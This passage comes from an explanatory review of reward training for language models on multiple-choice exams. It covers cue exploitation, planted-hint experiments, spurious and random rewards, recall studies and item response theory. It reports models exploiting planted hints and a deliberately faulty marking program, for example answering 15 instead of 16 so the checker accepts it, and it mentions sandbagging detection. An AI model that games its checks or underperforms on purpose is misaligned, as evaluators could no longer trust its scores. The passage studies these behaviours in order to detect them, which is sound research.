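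The Llama copies always did best when the test had as many options as the training items, and the Qwen2 copies roughly followed this pattern. The team later repeated the two extreme cases with Qwen2.5 14B and included the untrained model. The last two columns below apply the usual correction for guessing.

| Model | Options in training | Two-option test | Ten-option test | Two-option, corrected | Ten-option, corrected |
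|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 60.5% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 2 | 77.6% | 46.7% | 55.2% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2 7B | 10 | 68.7% | 50.1% | 37.4% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Untrained | 81.9% | 62.6% | 63.8% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 | 86.1% | 62.9% | 72.3% | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | 83.8% | 67.9% | 67.6% | 64.4% |

The effect of training was clearest in the 14-billion-parameter model. Training with two options raised its corrected two-option score by 8.5 points but its corrected ten-option score by only 0.3. A model that had learned more of the answers would have improved on both tests. Training with ten options did improve both, by 3.8 and 5.9 points. After ten-option training, the Llama copy scored on both tests exactly as if it knew 54% of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest.

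Part of the mismatch arises because models learn to favor the answer letters used in training, adapting to the format of the items instead of their subject. In two-option training, every right answer is A or B. Guo and colleagues tested the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on ten-option items whose correct answers were spread evenly over all ten letters. Copies trained with two options chose A and B far too often, copies trained with ten spread their choices almost evenly, and the untrained models fell in between. Favoring A and B lowers scores on a ten-option test, so it could hide some real learning.

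Partial knowledge may account for another part. A little knowledge is often enough to reject one random distractor but seldom enough to reject nine, so better partial knowledge would raise scores mostly on the two-option test, just as being better at spotting cues would.

More options also made the reward more accurate. The team had a language model judge 400 pairs of responses, and people checked its verdicts. Spurious rewards went to 24% of responses with two options and 9.5% with ten. But the more accurate reward didn't always produce a better model. Averaged over all five test formats, Qwen2 scored 58.9% when trained with two options and 58.8% with ten, while Llama scored 63.1% and 65.8%. This fits the earlier argument that lucky guesses mostly add noise.

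Adding distractors to the two-option items recovered much of the performance lost by training on only two options. When Qwen2 was trained on two-option items to which it had added eight distractors each, its score on the ten-option test rose from 46.7% to 50.7%, about the same as with the original ten options. Llama rose from 52.4% to 56.1%, still below the 58.6% it reached with the original options. Distractors from a much larger model worked no better than the models' own, so the improvement didn't depend on a stronger model's knowledge. Training on a mixture of all five formats worked about as well overall as training on the best single format.

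Guo and colleagues attribute the mismatch to "a fundamental property of LLMs", but three models with at most 14 billion parameters are weak evidence for such a broad claim. The paper reports no repeat runs for the grid, and with 1,413 test items a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points. The small differences between neighbouring formats may therefore be noise. The gap of almost 9 points between the two Qwen2 copies on the two-option test is much less likely to be noise.

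### Distractors that nobody chooses

In another experiment, Guo and colleagues kept two options per item but varied the distractor. They had a model answer each original item eight times and counted how often it chose each wrong option. The strongest distractor was the wrong option it chose most often, and the weakest was the one it chose least often. They then trained copies on items with the strongest, the weakest or a random distractor and tested each copy with all ten options.

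| Distractor kept in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Qwen2 scored almost 7 points lower, and Llama scored 3 points lower, when trained with the weakest distractors than with random ones. The models quickly came to answer most of these items correctly in every rollout, and their responses became shorter. The same thing may have happened in Med-RLVR, where the model also learned to earn the reward with less reasoning.

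This result could reflect test-wiseness, if the models learned to reject whatever looked implausible. They may also have learned to skip reasoning on easy two-option items, then kept answering briefly when faced with nine plausible distractors. Or the easy items may not have produced useful updates, which would have a similar effect. The team didn't report the untrained models' scores on this test, so it isn't clear whether weak distractors made the models worse or only taught them less.

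Guo and colleagues' results support the claim that very weak distractors do harm, but not their broader conclusion that strong distractors are essential. Choosing the strongest distractor instead of a random one gained only 0.3 to 0.8 points, well within the margin of error. When the larger DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the strongest distractors, both copies did slightly worse than with random ones. The team let each model choose its own distractors because a distractor that misleads one model may not mislead another. They also used this idea in a method for preparing training items that rewrites the distractors repeatedly.

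### Planting the answer in the question

Natural cues are hard to study because nobody controls them, so some researchers plant a hint in the training questions and check whether the model comes to depend on it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from Med-RLVR's, did this in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. They trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on open-ended questions in mathematics and programming.

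In the mathematics version, the question's index number was the correct answer, so a problem whose answer was 39 would be question 39, with no indication that the number mattered. In the programming version, the solution appeared at the start of the prompt without explanation. The team used GRPO to train one copy of the model on these questions and another on questions without hints. They continued until the first copy earned more reward than the second, which they took as a sign that it had discovered the hint.

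That copy did badly when the hint was missing or wrong. The team concludes that it had learned only to exploit the loophole and had lost its ability to reason. One question, however, asked how many of 93 pupils take only mathematics and gave no options. In the printed response, the model worked out the correct answer, 39, several times, then decided that 28 would better fit the options "typically provided in such problems" and answered 28.

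A related experiment put a deliberate fault in the marking program, so that it accepted any answer divisible by 5 as well as the correct one. In one example, the correct answer was the sum of two numbers the model had to calculate, 1 and 15. The model calculated both correctly but answered 15 instead of 16, and the program accepted it because 15 is divisible by 5.

It was hard to tell from the written reasoning whether a response depended on the index number. When GPT-4o judged this for responses from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, its F1 score was 0.62. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.) The team reached an F1 of 0.90 by measuring the model's confidence instead. They stopped the reasoning after each step, made the model answer at once and measured how strongly it favoured particular answers. Responses that relied on the index number tended to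 show high confidence from the start.

The method would be harder to apply to exam items. Early confidence is suspicious on a difficult mathematics problem because few people can see the answer before working it out. But on the grapefruit item, a model that remembers the gut enzyme and a model that always picks the longest option would both be confident from the first word.

Planted hints are also much easier to learn than natural cues. The index number appeared on every question and was always right, whereas only some exam items contain a cue, and most cues work only some of the time. The team had also chosen difficult problems, so solving them honestly earned less reward. In terms of the two routes, *b* was close to 1 and *a* was low, so the reward strongly favoured the hint. On many exam subjects, a model can do better by using what it knows. Li and colleagues' image-rating experiment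 is somewhat closer to real exams, because its cue was sometimes wrong.

An index number also has nothing to do with mathematics, so a model that relies on it learns nothing from it that would help once the hint is removed. Natural cues are more closely tied to the subject. A test-taker who notices that option B of the grapefruit item is the most detailed may also see that an enzyme in the gut wall is a plausible place for a drink to affect a drug. Shortening option B would remove the cue, but the test-taker would still have that partial knowledge and do better than a blind guess.

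## Does training on right letters add knowledge?

In Med-RLVR, the copy of the model trained with rewards scored about 8 points higher than the supervised copy on health questions from another exam, and the AlphaMed models improved on all six of their tests. Even if cues and the answer format explained none of this, the models could have improved in four ways, some of which add no medical knowledge.

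### Four kinds of gain

| What improved | On the grapefruit item | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | The model learns that the juice blocks a gut enzyme, which its earlier training text never taught it | It can answer an open question about the enzyme, which it never could before, however often it tried |
| Recall | The model had stored the fact but seldom produced it, and now usually does | It answers more open questions about single facts that the training items did not cover |
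| Reasoning | The model knew what the enzyme does and what the juice does, and now puts the two together | It improves on questions with several steps but not on single facts |
| Memory of the items | The model learns that the answer to this item is the option about the gut wall | It improves more on the training items than on new ones |

Memorizing answers can also add knowledge. A model that memorizes the text of option B has stored a true statement about pharmacology, which might help it answer an open question, while a model that memorizes only the letter B has learned nothing about drugs. A fact from one item can also help on another exam that asks about it, so researchers who want to measure recall or reasoning have to remove test questions that overlap with the training items.

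### How much a reward can convey

A reward of 1 or 0 conveys at most one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question. It conveys less when the result is predictable. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) gives the standard formula for a model that is right with probability *p*:

> H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit per rollout if half the rollouts are right, 0.54 bits if one in eight is right, and zero if all of them are.

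Rewards convey little information in total for a model with billions of parameters. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that reward training on 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, conveys at most 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. Supervised training conveys far more because it compares the model's prediction with the correct text at every word.

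In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems but adjusted only 13 numbers. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% when training could adjust all 7.6 billion parameters. The 40.3% and 55.2% scores come from another team's evaluation, so the comparison is approximate. Thirteen numbers hold at most a few hundred bits, which is too little to store many facts, so most of the 10-point gain must have come from using what the model had already learned.

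However, identifying the correct option out of four takes only 2 bits. If a model guesses blindly, a reward of 1 identifies the correct option and a reward of 0 rules one out, so each rollout provides 0.81 bits on average. Eight blind guesses include the correct option 90% of the time. The correct answers to Med-RLVR's 10,178 training items contain 20,000 to 24,000 bits in total, assuming four or five options each. Its ten passes through the items produced more than 100,000 rewards even if the model answered each item only once per pass. Repeated passes can therefore convey every answer, although each reward carries very little information.

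Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, trained three models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on open-ended mathematics problems. By the time scores on new problems had levelled off, the models had not improved on between 17% and 30% of the hard problems, although some rollouts had earned rewards. When training continued, the reward for some of these problems jumped while the score on new problems fell, a pattern that memorized answers would produce.

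Multiple-choice items could also teach facts that a model would never produce by itself. If a model never mentions the enzyme when answering an open question about grapefruit juice, it gets no reward and learns nothing. The exam item states the fact in option B, so training only has to make the model choose it over three other statements. GRPO then makes the text of the rewarded rollouts more likely, and that text often repeats the chosen option. Researchers could test whether the model retains the fact by asking it open questions about the training items before and after training.

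### Are the facts in medical reasoning more accurate?

*Knowledge or Reasoning* (2025) measured facts and reasoning separately in two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and a version of it that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The team trained them on about 40,000 medical problems, using supervised learning on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning, or both. The reinforcement learning rewarded free-form answers that another model judged correct, rather than multiple-choice letters.

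To score a response, GPT-4o split it into steps, picked out the medical claim in each and checked it against textbooks. The Knowledge Index is the percentage of steps that agree with the textbooks. A separate measure, Info Gain, records how much each step helps the untrained Qwen model predict the right answer. These are the average Knowledge Index scores for Qwen2.5 on five medical tests:

| Training | Knowledge Index |
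|---|---|
| None | 49.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 60.2 |
| Supervised learning only | 63.4 |
| Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 64.2 |

Reinforcement learning alone thus raised the index by 10.5 points, though the paper gives 12.4 elsewhere. The team argues that the model mostly learned to drop reasoning that contained false claims, rather than learning new facts. In its example, a patient loses hearing after chemotherapy. Both cisplatin and carboplatin can cause this, but the question also describes how the drug works. The model with only supervised training chose carboplatin and misdescribed its mechanism, while the model that also had reinforcement learning chose cisplatin.

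One example can't establish the explanation, but the explanation fits how the index works. The index covers only the claims a model writes down, not everything it has stored, so a model can raise its index by leaving out doubtful sentences, without learning anything.

Neither measure explains the gain in exam scores. When the team added reinforcement learning after supervised learning, Qwen2.5's average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 60.0%, but its Knowledge Index rose by less than a point and its Info Gain stayed the same. On PubMedQA, accuracy rose by 7 points while the Knowledge Index fell by almost 5. Textbook facts may matter less there, because each question comes with a research abstract. Most of the five tests list the possible answers, so the model may have improved by using partial knowledge or cues to choose among them, or by stating its final answer more clearly.

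The result also depended on the starting model. In the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, adding reinforcement learning lowered average accuracy from 38.1% to 31.5% and the Knowledge Index from 56.5 to 54.3.

### Recall without reasoning

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) isolated recall more cleanly in *Beyond Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train three models on short factual questions and told the models to answer without reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, compared each answer with the correct one, and a match earned a reward of 1. The team removed any test question that asked for the same fact as a training question. Gains on the test therefore couldn't come from written reasoning or from remembering the training questions or the facts in them.

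| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo-2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5% → 69.9% | 54.9% → 65.9% | 49.4% → 59.9% |
| Natural Questions | 30.2% → 46.4% | 22.8% → 36.9% | 21.4% → 34.1% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 31.4% | 21.1% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 22.3% |
| SimpleQA | 5.4% → 4.7% | 3.6% → 4.3% | 4.2% → 3.9% |

The gains also appeared in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6% on Natural Questions, a benchmark drawn from real Google searches. SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, was the exception. The models may never have stored the facts it covers, or may have stored them too weakly for training to improve recall.

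Yang and colleagues then asked the same questions many times. On Natural Questions, one or two attempts after training were about as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 attempts before it. With 256 attempts, the models before this training almost caught up. They conclude that the reward made stored facts easier to retrieve and added few new ones. Luck may explain some of the catching up, since 256 guesses at a year or a common surname will often include the right one.

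Some of the gain may also come from clearer answers. In a check of 200 answers, the judging model's only mistakes were rejecting answers that people accepted. It agreed with people on 89% of answers before training and 95% after. If the sample was representative, the drop in wrong rejections could explain up to 6 points of an average gain of about 10 on the first three tests. With only about 100 answers from each stage, the difference could also be chance.

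The most useful training questions were those that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. The model still produced some right answers during training, and the reward strengthened them. This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that some mathematics problems stayed unlearned despite rewards, because Yang and colleagues measured how much hard questions helped with other questions, while Chen, He and Zhao measured improvement on the hard problems themselves.

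A model that reasons before answering can improve its recall too. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained one such model, GPT-OSS-20B, on TriviaQA. They scored it strictly, by exact match with a reference answer, and leniently, by having another model extract the answer from a longer reply.

| Test questions | Strict, before → after | Lenient, before → after |
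|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% → 63.6% | 60.1% → 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 6.0% → 18.2% | 30.7% → 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% → 17.0% | 25.5% → 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 1.8% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 4.1% |

Most of the large gain in strict scores came from the model answering in the expected form, which training encouraged by giving an exact match twice the reward of a longer answer that contained the right one. The strict scores alone therefore overstate how much more the model recalled.

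The written reasoning didn't clearly improve. When the trained model correctly answered a question that the original had missed, it often just named the answer sooner. Med-RLVR's model also began to name its answer first, which could have been a sign that it had stopped working from the question. Unlike Med-RLVR's questions, these had no options to choose from, so early answers can accompany better recall.

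Both recall studies rewarded free-form answers. Rewarding letters encourages recall less, because a model can also earn the reward by guessing or eliminating options. The studies show that right-or-wrong rewards can make stored facts easier to use, but they don't show that letter rewards have the same effect.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A score can rise even when the rewards contain no information about the right answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with five kinds of reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. They call a reward spurious when it tracks correctness poorly or not at all. Guo uses the term more narrowly, for a right choice with flawed reasoning. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of open competition problems.

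| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 points |

For the wrong-answer reward, the team kept only problems on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. Many of these answers may have been nearly right, so the reward could still favour mostly sound work, but that can't explain the coin-toss result.

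The effect depended heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. They also helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much less on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training text was collected. Rewards that ignored or contradicted the correct answers changed its score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

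Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, 65% of its responses contained code, although it could not run the code. Those responses were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

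Random rewards should cancel out on average, so something else must have favoured the habit. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which limits how much GRPO can change the probability of each word in one round of updates. If the limit is 20% of the word's previous probability, a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The upper limit never restricts a word at 90%, because a 20% rise would take it past 100%. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. When the team removed it, random rewards no longer reliably raised the score, though scores in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

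Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, blame contamination instead, meaning that the test problems were in the model's earlier training text. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a more recent test, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly.

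The team then trained Qwen on newly generated arithmetic, which it couldn't have memorized. Only correct rewards produced steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding every wrong answer quickly damaged the model. Wu and colleagues also found that the untrained model did much better on MATH-500 without the chat layout used in training, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a related concern by comparing the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results.

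Contamination doesn't explain every case. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) reports gains beyond contaminated tests and proposes that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models produce fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by chance. But Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards, and the later checkpoint gained more. Both checkpoints were rewarded for the same number of wrong responses, so the starting model must also matter in some other way.

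In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy on newly generated arithmetic problems started at 20.5% and reached 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. The model can't have learned any mathematics from meaningless questions and random rewards, so the training must have brought out an ability it already had.

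*Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, describes the explanation as unsettled, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The dispute matters less for interpreting exam scores, because under any of these explanations, scores can rise a lot without the model learning from the answer key.

A useful control would be to train another copy on the same items with random rewards. Researchers would need to train several copies with each type of reward, since random rewards give very different results from run to run. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, but that was only 7.7 points more than the gain from random rewards. This concern applies less to AlphaMed than it would to a Qwen model, because AlphaMed started from Llama.

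### What students learn from multiple-choice practice

People can learn both by studying for a test and by taking it. *Multiple-Choice Tests Exonerated, at Least of Some Charges* (Little, Bjork and colleagues, 2012) tested whether multiple-choice practice makes students recall what they have read, or only recognize it. The practice questions had plausible wrong options that were the right answers to related questions. Suppose a question asks which vitamin prevents scurvy and offers vitamins C, D and B1. A student who rejects vitamin D because it prevents rickets has practised a second fact. Multiple-choice practice improved later recall on both the original and the related questions, while open-question practice improved it only on the original ones.

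Practice can also teach errors. Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, gave students multiple-choice questions and later asked them for the answers without showing options, warning them not to guess. The earlier test helped them overall, but the more distractors they had read, the less it helped and the more often they gave a distractor as their answer.

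Models in reward training learn differently from these students. Students can remember a distractor just from reading it, but GRPO adjusts only the probability of what the model writes, so a distractor has little effect unless the model discusses or chooses it. The students also got no correction after the first test, whereas the program marks every rollout and training makes wrong choices less likely. Successful recall strengthens a student's memory, but a model doesn't change when all its rollouts answer an item correctly.

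A model can still learn falsehoods, but more easily from right answers than from wrong ones. For example, it might reject vitamin D "because it prevents beriberi" (vitamin B1 does that) and then correctly choose vitamin C. That rollout earns the full reward, so training makes the false claim more likely along with the right letter, unless the claim appears just as often in rollouts with wrong answers.

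## What can item response theory detect?

Two copies of a model could each gain ten points on an exam, one by learning pharmacology and the other by learning to pick long options. Their totals would match, but the gains would come from different items. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models, first developed for tests of people, that predict how likely each test-taker is to answer each item correctly. Researchers can then look for items or test-takers whose results don't fit the predictions.

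### The three-parameter model

A widely used version for multiple-choice exams gives the probability of a right answer as

> P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, usually on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other three numbers describe the item. The lower asymptote *c*, often called the guessing parameter, is the probability that someone with extremely low ability answers correctly. Difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which the probability of a correct answer is halfway between *c* and 1. Discrimination, *a*, determines how steeply the probability rises around that point. A program estimates all these numbers together from a table of which test-takers got which items right.

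Suppose an item has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0, and a test-taker has an ability of −1. The fraction 1/(1 + e^1.5) is 0.18. If the item has four options and no cue, so that *c* = 0.25, the test-taker's chance of answering correctly is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.39. If a cue raises *c* to 0.45, the chance becomes 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.55.

| Ability θ | Chance if *c* = 0.25 | Chance if *c* = 0.45 | Difference |
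|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 26% | 46% | 20 points |
| −1 | 39% | 55% | 16 points |
| 0 | 63% | 73% | 10 points |
| 2 | 96% | 97% | 1 point |

The cue makes almost no difference to strong test-takers, who would have answered correctly anyway, so evidence of the cue has to come mainly from weak test-takers.

### Reading the guessing parameter

If test-takers who know nothing guess blindly, *c* should be about 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of options. A higher value means that the weakest test-takers do better than blind guessing, possibly because of a cue. On the grapefruit item, *c* would be 0.33 if they could only rule out the absurd option D, and close to 1 if they all chose the longest option. But *c* can also be high because even the weakest people who take a medical exam usually know enough biology to rule out an option. A high *c* is therefore a reason to inspect an item, but it doesn't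 prove that the item contains a cue.

A *c* below 1/*k* suggests a strong distractor. Suppose that half of the people who don't know the answer to a four-option item share a misconception and choose the same wrong option, while the other half guess blindly. Only 12.5% of the whole group will choose the right answer. Language models also tend to agree on their mistakes. *FinExam-10K* (2026) examined 369 hard finance exam items with two or three distractors each. On the median item, 92% of the models' wrong answers went to the same distractor, compared with about 60% if they had chosen among the distractors at random.

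The guessing parameter is hard to estimate because it mainly affects the success rates of very weak test-takers, and there are few of them. The cued item in the table has *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.45. An easier item with no cue, with *a* = 1.14, *b* = −0.64 and *c* = 0.25, would have success rates within 4 percentage points of the cued item's at every ability from −1 to 2. Even with 100 test-takers of the same ability, luck alone would typically move a success rate by 4 or 5 points, which is enough to hide the difference. The success rates differ clearly only among very weak test-takers. At an ability of −3, 46% would get the cued item right and 30% would get the easier item right.

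Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Every Wrong Answer Counts* that guessing parameters are usually poorly identified. In their tests on 189 language models, adding the guessing parameter *c* raised IRT's accuracy in predicting whether held-out answers were right or wrong only from 81.6% to 82.3%.

Estimates of *c* do contain some signal, though. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) fitted the three-parameter model separately to translations of the same items, using about 100 language models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They measured how well the translations agreed on the ranking of items, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). On MMLU, agreement was 0.37–0.55 for *c*, 0.52–0.66 for difficulty and 0.17–0.28 for discrimination. However, agreement on *c* also reached 0.41 on a set of mathematics problems with no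 answer options, where guessing should almost never work. The estimates there must have reflected something else, perhaps how easy the problems were.

### Which wrong option did they choose?

Right-or-wrong marking discards the identity of the chosen distractor. In 1972 Darrell Bock proposed a model that keeps it, by giving each option *k* its own slope *s*ₖ and baseline *t*ₖ:

> P(option k) = e^(sₖθ + tₖ) / (the sum of this term over all options)

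An option's baseline measures how attractive it is to a test-taker of average ability, and its slope determines whether it becomes more or less attractive as ability rises. The key should have a high slope. Distractor C on the grapefruit item might attract people who know a little about how the body absorbs drugs, and D should attract hardly anyone.

Choosing a lengthened distractor is clearer evidence of cue use than choosing a correct answer that is also the longest option, so researchers could check whether a model chooses long distractors more often as training proceeds.

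Fei and colleagues adapted Bock's model to 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks. They used the probabilities each language model gave to the options to estimate its general confidence, its preference for certain answer positions and the positions it falls back on when an item is too hard. An average item provided about twice as much information about ability when they considered which wrong option a model preferred. The ability estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with a ranking based on human preferences, compared with 0.87 for raw accuracy.

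The fallback term covers only positions, so it would not detect a habit of choosing long or qualified options. It also improved prediction accuracy only slightly, from 83.8% to 84.0%. All the models answered without written reasoning, and small habits like these may matter more or less when models reason first.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger effect with a different approach. The researchers analysed 1,348 language models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and estimated how much better or worse each model did on items with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes" or "A". Two of the models differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761. When the researchers removed the estimated effect of these differences from the models' scores, the two models moved hundreds of places in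 the ranking, in opposite directions.

A model that tends to answer "No" scores higher on items where "No" is correct and lower on the others, so its total depends partly on how often "No" is correct. The grouping of items by correct answer was also stronger when the researchers scored the option letters than when they scored the options' text, which suggests that part of the grouping came from the format. But items with different answers can also differ in content. On a navigation task, for example, showing that a route returns to its start may require different reasoning from showing that it doesn't.

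Neither method shows why a model chose the right option. *Microstate Response Model* (2026) extends Bock's idea by assuming several hidden reasons behind each response, including lucky guesses when the response is right. However, the responses only partly determine the terms for those reasons, and researchers must decide how many reasons to allow for each item.

### Odd patterns of answers

Researchers use person-fit statistics to find test-takers whose pattern of answers is unlikely given their ability. Suppose someone has a 90%, 80%, 30% and 20% chance of answering each of four items correctly. The probability of getting the two easy items right and the two hard ones wrong is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.40. The probability of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0012, although both patterns give a score of two out of four.

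One of the most popular such statistics, *l*_z, dates from 1985. It measures how many standard deviations the logarithm of a pattern's probability lies from its expected value. The first pattern scores about +0.9 and the second about −4.4, so the second would stand out. According to *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026), Tom Snijders showed in 2001 that *l*_z does not follow the standard bell curve when researchers estimate ability from test results, as they nearly always do. Cut-offs based on that curve can therefore flag the wrong number of people.

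A model that relies on answer length could produce an odd pattern of responses, getting some hard items right when the key is long and some easy ones wrong when a distractor is long. But a model that had memorized some of the items could produce an equally odd pattern. And if most of the other models also rely on length, items with a long key will look easy, and a model that doesn't use length might be the one whose pattern looks odd.

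Some language models respond in ways that fit the theory poorly. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on medical exam items. Some did worse as the items became harder, as IRT predicts, while others were much less sensitive to difficulty. This weaker sensitivity could come from cues, but it could equally come from guessing or trouble with the answer format. The models had to reply with a single letter, and the scoring program treated anything else as a failure.

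### Items that are easier for one group

Differential item functioning (DIF) means that an item is easier for one group than for another at equal ability. A mathematics problem about cricket might be harder for American pupils than for English pupils who are equally good at mathematics, because the Americans don't know the rules of the game. A gap in raw scores doesn't prove DIF, since one group may just be better at mathematics.

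Researchers therefore need anchor items, which they assume work the same way for both groups. They use the anchors to put the groups on one ability scale and then test whether each remaining item is easier or harder than expected. To do this for translated items, Dhar and colleagues took as anchors for each language the quarter of items whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They used the anchors to match the scale to English, tested how far every other item had shifted, and corrected for the false positives that thousands of tests would produce. They concluded that specific items had shifted, rather than the whole test becoming unreliable in some languages.

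The method can also compare a language model before and after training, by treating the two versions as the groups and testing the cued items for a shift. Dhar and colleagues looked only for shifts in difficulty, which change the chance of a correct answer across a wide range of ability. A cue that raises *c* mostly helps weak test-takers, so a test for cue use must let the size of the shift vary with ability.

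### IRT on AI benchmarks

Researchers have so far used IRT on language models mainly to improve benchmarks and make them cheaper to run. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a fourth parameter, *d*, to look for wrong answer keys. It replaces 1 as the upper limit of the curve and represents the success rate of an arbitrarily strong model. They ran 114 models on seven benchmarks and fitted each item twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. If the second fit was better, stronger models were less likely to choose the keyed answer, which is a sign that the key may be wrong.

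About 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had wrong keys, according to labels mainly from another language model. A simpler ranking, based on how often the ten strongest models disagreed with the key, reached 91.5%, so the more elaborate method added only a little. Models' answers alone also can't distinguish a wrong key from a distractor plausible enough to mislead strong models.

Land and Bikel included six reward models, which developers train to judge other models' responses. On preference benchmarks, one of them matched the suspected wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for the other five. Better knowledge can't explain agreement with wrong answers. Land and Bikel suspect that this model's training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that its developers optimized it for them, but they couldn't check either. A similar test could be useful for models trained on exam items,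 because a model that increasingly matched wrong keys on new items from the same source would probably have learned the item writers' habits.

Other researchers use IRT to shorten tests. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that an item gives the most information when it discriminates well and its difficulty is close to the test-taker's ability, so adaptive tests choose each new item using the answers so far. The system in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives at least 30 items and at most 500, stopping when its estimate of a model's ability is precise enough. Fei and colleagues kept most of the ranking from their 31,554 items using only 41. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that about ten adaptively chosen items were enough for several safety benchmarks. They also used IRT to detect simple forms of sandbagging,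 where a model deliberately scores below its ability.

An efficient test can still measure the wrong thing. If stronger models are also better at using cues, cued items may discriminate well, and a program that selects informative items could favour them. The more complex formulas can also select worse items. When Dhar and colleagues kept half of the MMLU items, choosing them by difficulty alone preserved the ranking of new models perfectly in the median case, but with difficulty, discrimination and guessing together, the correlation with the full ranking fell to 0.69.

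### Comparing a model before and after training

These methods could be combined to test whether reward training makes a model test-wise. The following design is a proposal, which researchers would still have to validate on real training runs:

1. Sort new exam items into a cued set and a clean set. The cued set could include items whose key is much longer than the distractors, or items that Balepur and colleagues' BenchMarker flags because models find the key from the options without inferring the question.
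2. Have a large panel of other language models answer every item, and use their answers to estimate *a*, *b* and *c*.
3. Test the model before and after training, and estimate its ability each time from the clean items alone.
4. Use each ability to predict the model's accuracy on the cued items, and compare the predictions with its actual scores.

In an invented example, every item has *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0. The panel's answers give *c* = 0.25 for the clean items and 0.35 for the cued ones.

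| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean items | 39% | 49% |
| Ability estimated from clean items | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Predicted accuracy on cued items | 47% | 56% |
| Actual accuracy on cued items | 47% | 66% |
| Difference | 0 points | 10 points |

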